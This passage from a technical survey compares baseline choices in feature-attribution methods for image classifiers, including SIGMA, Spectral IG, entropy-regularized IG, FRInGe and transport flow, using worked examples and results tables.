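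| Divide the bias's share equally | 7.5 | 0.5 | None | 8 |

Implementations often add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value close to zero, but this loses some relevance. If the added number were 2, an exaggerated value, the first row would become 4.8, −0.8 and 2.4, which sum to 6.4.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has no baseline setting, but its basic rule gives an input of zero no relevance, so it implicitly uses zero as the baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved that the rule matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions output 0 at 0.

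### A search that ends at a baseline

SIGMA, the 2026 method of Henry and colleagues, works on images, and its developers call it "baseline-free". It starts from the image and alters it until the classifier no longer recognizes it:

1. Draw a random pattern of small increases and decreases, one per pixel. Run the model on the image with the pattern added and again with it subtracted.
2. Use the difference between the two outputs to estimate which direction lowers the model's confidence in its original answer, and move the image a short way in that direction.
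3. Compute the gradient at the new image and rescale it so that its entries sum to the drop in confidence.
4. Repeat until the confidence falls below 1%, then add up the rescaled gradients.

If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps and gᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is pixel i's gradient there, the attribution over N steps is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{g_i^{(k)}}{\sum_j g_j^{(k)}}\,\big[f(x^{(k-1)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

SIGMA's pixel attributions sum to f(x) − f(x⁽ᴺ⁾), so the last image, x⁽ᴺ⁾, serves as a baseline, although the search supplies it instead of the user. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that a complete method needs some reference output if it assigns zero attribution to features the model ignores. In SIGMA, the stopping rule determines that output.

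That rule makes the total stable. If the classifier starts with a confidence of 0.90, the total must lie between 0.89 and 0.90, whichever random path the search takes. This guarantee holds only for probabilities, not raw scores. Final confidences of 0.009 and 0.001 differ by 0.008 as probabilities but by about 2.2 as raw scores in a two-class model.

The final images make odd reference points. Henry and colleagues show seven paths from one photograph of a goldfish, ending at images that still look like the original to a person but that the classifier labels as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead. Sundararajan and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of baseline by requiring a complete absence of signal as well as a score near zero, and these images still show a goldfish. They are more useful for studying how easily the classifier can be fooled.

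SIGMA's formula also leaves out how far each pixel moved. In the linear example, the gradient (2, −1) sums to 1, so a fall in output from 8 to 3 always gives the attributions (10, −5). This allocation is stable because it is a multiple of the gradient. IG gives (6, −1) if the path ends at (0, 0) and (4, +1) if it ends at (1, 2). For the model x₁ − x₂, the gradients sum to zero, so SIGMA's formula is undefined.

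Henry and colleagues average seven paths to reduce randomness, and they report that the method is robust over a broad range of step sizes and noise levels. These are settings of the search, so we can't infer from this robustness how the attributions would change if the search aimed for a different kind of endpoint.

### A new path from the same baseline

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, keep the user's baseline and change the path. The straight line of IG brings in an image's broad shapes and its fine noise at the same rate. Spectral IG brings in the broad shapes first:

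1. Subtract the baseline from the image. For each colour channel, this gives a matrix of pixel differences.
2. Split the matrix into simple patterns with a singular value decomposition, which ranks them by strength. The strongest patterns usually capture large shapes, and the weakest capture texture and noise.
3. Start at the baseline and fade in the patterns, strongest first, until the image is complete.
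4. At every step, multiply each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel, and add up the results.

Let σᵢ be the strength of pattern i and σ₁ that of the strongest. Pattern i starts to appear at the fraction

$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

of the path and is fully present at sᵢ + ω. The overlap ω controls how many patterns fade in at once. At the recommended value of 0.4, the strongest pattern appears over the first 40% of the path, one half as strong appears between 30% and 70%, and one a tenth as strong appears between 54% and 94%. At ω = 1 all the patterns appear together, and the method becomes ordinary IG.

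Spectral IG changes only the path used by IG, so it is complete and its attributions have the same total as IG's. In a linear model, the individual attributions are also the same, so moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 2) still changes them from (6, −1) to (4, +1).

#### The three-baseline test

Kim and colleagues tested sensitivity to the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18. They compared Spectral IG with IG and with Guided IG, which moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Their measure was DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, so a high value is good. The results were:

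| Method | Black image | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.1471 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.0780 |
| Spectral IG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.0316 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the spectral path is robust to the choice of baseline. The results support that conclusion for the quality of the ranking on this classifier, since Spectral IG's score varied about a fifth as much as IG's.

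Spectral IG's totals vary with the baseline just as IG's do. If the model's score is 12 for a photograph and 1, 2 and 6 for its three baselines, both methods give totals of 11, 10 and 6. DiffID can't measure this variation because it uses only the order of the pixels.

A steady DiffID also does not guarantee a steady allocation, because two different rankings can be equally good. For the model x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0.5) gives the attributions (1, 0.5), and the baseline (0.5, 0) gives (0.5, 1), which reverses the ranking. If the test replaces features with zeros and adds up the outputs, both rankings have an insertion score of 1 + 2 = 3 and a deletion score of 1 + 0 = 1. DiffID is therefore 2 for both baselines, and its range is zero.

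IG's range is wide largely because it scores poorly with a black image. With the blurred copy, it trails Spectral IG by only 0.01. The order of the methods also depends on the baseline. Guided IG is second with a black image, first with the mean colour and last with the blurred copy. Kim and colleagues used a black image, the baseline that favours Spectral IG most, for all three methods in their main comparison.

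The overlap is a new setting that can matter as much as the baseline did for IG. On photographs of pets, raising the overlap ω from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered Spectral IG's DiffID from 0.521 to 0.363 with the same type of classifier. Scores were generally stable for ω between 0.3 and 0.5. In a small trial on text, the method came close to IG only when the overlap was large, probably because the strongest patterns in a table of word representations don't correspond to anything like a large shape. Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline as a limitation.

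#### Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* also keeps an explicit baseline. It puts the features in a random order, switches them from their baseline values to their input values in groups of m, and uses IG to divide each group's change in output among its features. It then averages the results over orders. The baseline Shapley value is the case where m = 1, and IG is the case where all features form one group.

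For an intermediate case, take x₁x₂² with a third feature that the model ignores, and move from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to the input (1, 1, 1) in groups of two. Each feature is equally likely to come last:

- If the ignored feature is last, x₁ and x₂ move together, and IG gives them 1/3 and 2/3.
- If x₂ is last, the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets 1.
- If x₁ is last, x₁ gets 1 for the same reason.

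The averages are 4/9 for x₁ and 5/9 for x₂. They lie between the baseline Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) and the IG values (1/3, 2/3), and each pair sums to 1.

The paper proves that the method satisfies completeness and seven other axioms for every group size. One of them is affine scale invariance, so shifting the data leaves the attributions unchanged only if the baseline shifts as well. The user must still choose a baseline, in addition to a group size.

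The method samples pixel orders because even a 28 × 28 image has about 10¹⁹³⁰ of them. With large groups, it was much faster than estimating the baseline Shapley value and gave very similar image attributions. The sampled method also had the best average deletion score on all three image classifiers in the paper. Deletion scores measure how well a method ranks pixels, so this result does not show how the attributions change with the baseline.

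### Dividing each change by sensitivity

IG credits a feature for its gradient and for the distance it travels from the baseline. Entropy-regularized IG drops the distance. It follows the same straight line, but at each step k it divides the change in output among the features with weights that depend only on their gradients:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\big[f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

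Features with steep gradients get larger weights, and the temperature τ controls how much larger. The procedure takes one gradient per step:

1. Move to the next point on the line and record the change in the model's output.
2. Compute the gradient there, square its entries and turn them into weights that sum to 1.
3. Give each feature its weighted share of the change, and add this to its running total.

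Because the weights sum to 1, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x'), apart from rounding error, even with very few steps. Users therefore can't tell from the completeness residual whether they have chosen too few steps.

In the linear example, the weighted attributions are the same from the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 2), whereas IG's attribution for x₂ changes sign. The squared gradients are 4 and 1, so at the paper's usual temperature of 3 the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The total is 5 from either baseline, so the attributions are (3.66, 1.34) in both cases.

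The attributions can seriously misrepresent the model, though. Moving x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output, yet x₂ gets a positive attribution. A feature that the model ignores also gets credit, because a gradient of zero still has a positive weight. If we add such a feature to the linear model, it receives 0.81 of the total of 5. At very high temperatures, all the features get equal shares, so the allocation is perfectly stable but useless for comparing features.

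*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* also tests a signed version, which multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. In the linear example, this gives (3.66, −1.34). The second attribution now has the right sign for the baseline (0, 0), but the attributions sum to 2.31 instead of 5. On all six ImageNet classifiers, the signed maps overlapped better with the objects in the photographs but had worse deletion scores.

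#### The twelve-baseline results

The same paper tested twelve baselines on two classifiers, EVA-02 (a vision transformer) and ResNet101 (a convolutional network). Five were solid colours (black, white, a random colour, and the mean and median colours). The others were two kinds of noise, a blurred copy of the image and four scrambled versions of it. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match.

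| Classifier and score | Five solid colours | All twelve baselines |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, insertion | 0.587–0.591 | 0.549–0.618 |
| EVA-02, deletion | 0.537–0.538 | 0.537–0.659 |
| EVA-02, overlap | 0.121–0.132 | 0.027–0.132 |
| ResNet101, insertion | 0.482–0.492 | 0.425–0.492 |
| ResNet101, deletion | 0.325–0.328 | 0.325–0.376 |
| ResNet101, overlap | 0.156–0.162 | 0.137–0.166 |

For both classifiers, the solid colours get nearly the same scores as each other. The other baselines differ more, and their effects depend on the model. Noise from a normal distribution cut the overlap by three quarters for EVA-02 but hardly changed it for ResNet101. Uniform noise gave EVA-02 its best insertion score. For ResNet101, it gave the best overlap but lowered the insertion score by 7%.

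None of these scores compares the attributions themselves across baselines, and the totals vary exactly as IG's do. The test also covers only entropy-regularized IG, so it can't show that the method is less sensitive to the baseline than competing methods. The paper argues that its comparisons between methods still hold because every method used the same baseline. Kim and colleagues' results are a counterexample, because the methods in each column shared a baseline and their order still changed from column to column.

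The word "stable" in the title means that the attributions change little when the image changes slightly. By that measure, entropy-regularized IG was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method. Some of this advantage probably comes from nearly equal weights, which limit how much the attributions can change. In the paper's experiments, instability fell sharply as the temperature rose towards 3.

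### Letting the method find the reference

*FRInGe* replaces the baseline image with the maximum-entropy neutral prediction, in which every class is equally likely. It changes the image until the model's predictions come close to that state:

1. Record the model's class probabilities for the image, and set equal probabilities as the target.
2. Plan a series of intermediate predictions between the two.
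3. Adjust the image so that the model's prediction moves towards the next one in the series. Limit the size of each adjustment, and discourage speckled changes.
4. At each adjustment, multiply the average gradient of the explained class's raw score by the change in each pixel. Add up the results, and reverse the signs so that they describe the change from the final image back to the original.

The method sets the series by taking the square roots of the probabilities, which places every prediction on a sphere, and then following the shortest arc. For two classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the point halfway to an even split is about 0.72 and 0.28, rather than the 0.7 and 0.3 that a straight line would give.

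The user no longer chooses a baseline image, but the attributions still measure a difference from one, the final image. The completeness residual relative to that image averaged 1.1% of the change in output for ResNet-18 and 1.4% for VGG-19, but 18% for ResNet-101, 21% for ResNet-152 and 42% for ResNet-50.

The final image may also miss the target. *FRInGe* measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfectly even prediction. Without the limit on how far the image could move at each step, the average gap was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for ResNet-50. A prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes would have a gap of 2.4. The limit usually reduced the completeness residual but tended to widen this gap.

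Even a baseline image with a perfectly neutral prediction wouldn't determine the attribution total. Adding 5 to every class's raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so two neutral baselines can differ by 5 in the raw score of the explained class, and the totals measured from them would then differ by 5 as well. Explaining the class's probability instead would remove this ambiguity, because that probability is always 1/1,000 when 1,000 classes are equally likely.

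The paper used only the uniform target, though it notes that other targets, such as a tie between two classes, may suit other purposes. In tests with small changes to the input, FRInGe was typically less sensitive than IG for two classifiers and more sensitive for four. FRInGe is also slower, taking 44 to 319 seconds per image compared with 2 to 15 seconds for IG with 300 steps.

Like Expected Gradients and Canonical Integrated Gradients, the transport-flow method of Zhang and colleagues replaces a single baseline with a reference distribution, but it gives each input its own baseline instead of averaging over that distribution. It trains an image-generating model to turn random noise into realistic images with as little movement as possible, then runs the model backwards from the input to find the noise image that would have produced it. The method uses that noise image as the baseline and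 adds up gradients along the route between it and the input.

In the ideal case, the route is a straight line and the method is IG with a specially matched baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared their learned route with a straight line between the same endpoints. The straight line did slightly better on deletion and the learned route slightly better on insertion, so the method's main contribution is its choice of baseline.

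That choice affects how attribution totals compare between inputs. Suppose a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the data, and the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If both are normally distributed, the matching that moves values least pairs a value of 14 with a baseline of 2 and a value of 6 with a baseline of −2, because each value is as many standard deviations from its mean as its baseline is. For the model f(x) = x, the totals are 12 and 8, which differ by 4 although the predictions differ by 8. With a fixed baseline, the difference between two totals always equals the difference between the predictions.

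If an engineer first rescales the feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the data already match the noise. The mapping with the least movement then leaves every input where it is, so each input becomes its own baseline and gets an attribution of zero. Zhang and colleagues' uniqueness theorem excludes this case by assuming a path that is never stationary. The problem is less severe for images because they don't follow a normal distribution, but the example shows that attributions can depend heavily on the choice of noise.

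Zhang and colleagues' comparison of random seeds shows how reproducible the learned baselines and routes are, not what would happen with another noise distribution.

### Comparison of the methods

In the table, "not measured" means that the studies above contain no direct comparison of the attributions or totals across references. Entries on sum stability follow from the formulas unless the table gives a measurement.

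| Method | Reference | Complete? | Sum stability | Evidence of allocation stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | User's baseline | Yes | Depends on the model's outputs at the baselines | Attributions can change sign while the total stays fixed |
| Plain gradient | None | No | No baseline to change | No baseline to change |
| FullGrad | Zero, for inputs and biases | Only with the bias scores included | Features' total can change when the data shift | Not measured |
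| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Zero, built into the basic rule | Depends on the treatment of biases | Features' total is 5 or 8 in the linear example | A version with a zero root point failed the data-shift test |
| SIGMA | Image at which the search stops | Yes, relative to that image | Varies by less than 0.01 on the probability scale | Reported as robust to step size and noise level |
| Spectral IG | User's baseline | Yes | Same as IG | Not measured; DiffID varied by 0.0316 |
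| Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley | User's baseline | Yes | Same as IG | Main results concern speed and deletion scores |
| Entropy-regularized IG | User's baseline | Yes, for any number of steps | Same as IG | Not measured; quality scores varied with baseline and classifier |
| FRInGe | Image found by aiming for equal class probabilities | Approximately, with average residuals of 1% to 42% | Not measured | Not measured |
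| Transport flow | Learned noise image for each input | Approximately, with a 5% residual at 50 steps | Not measured | Rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.88 across training seeds |
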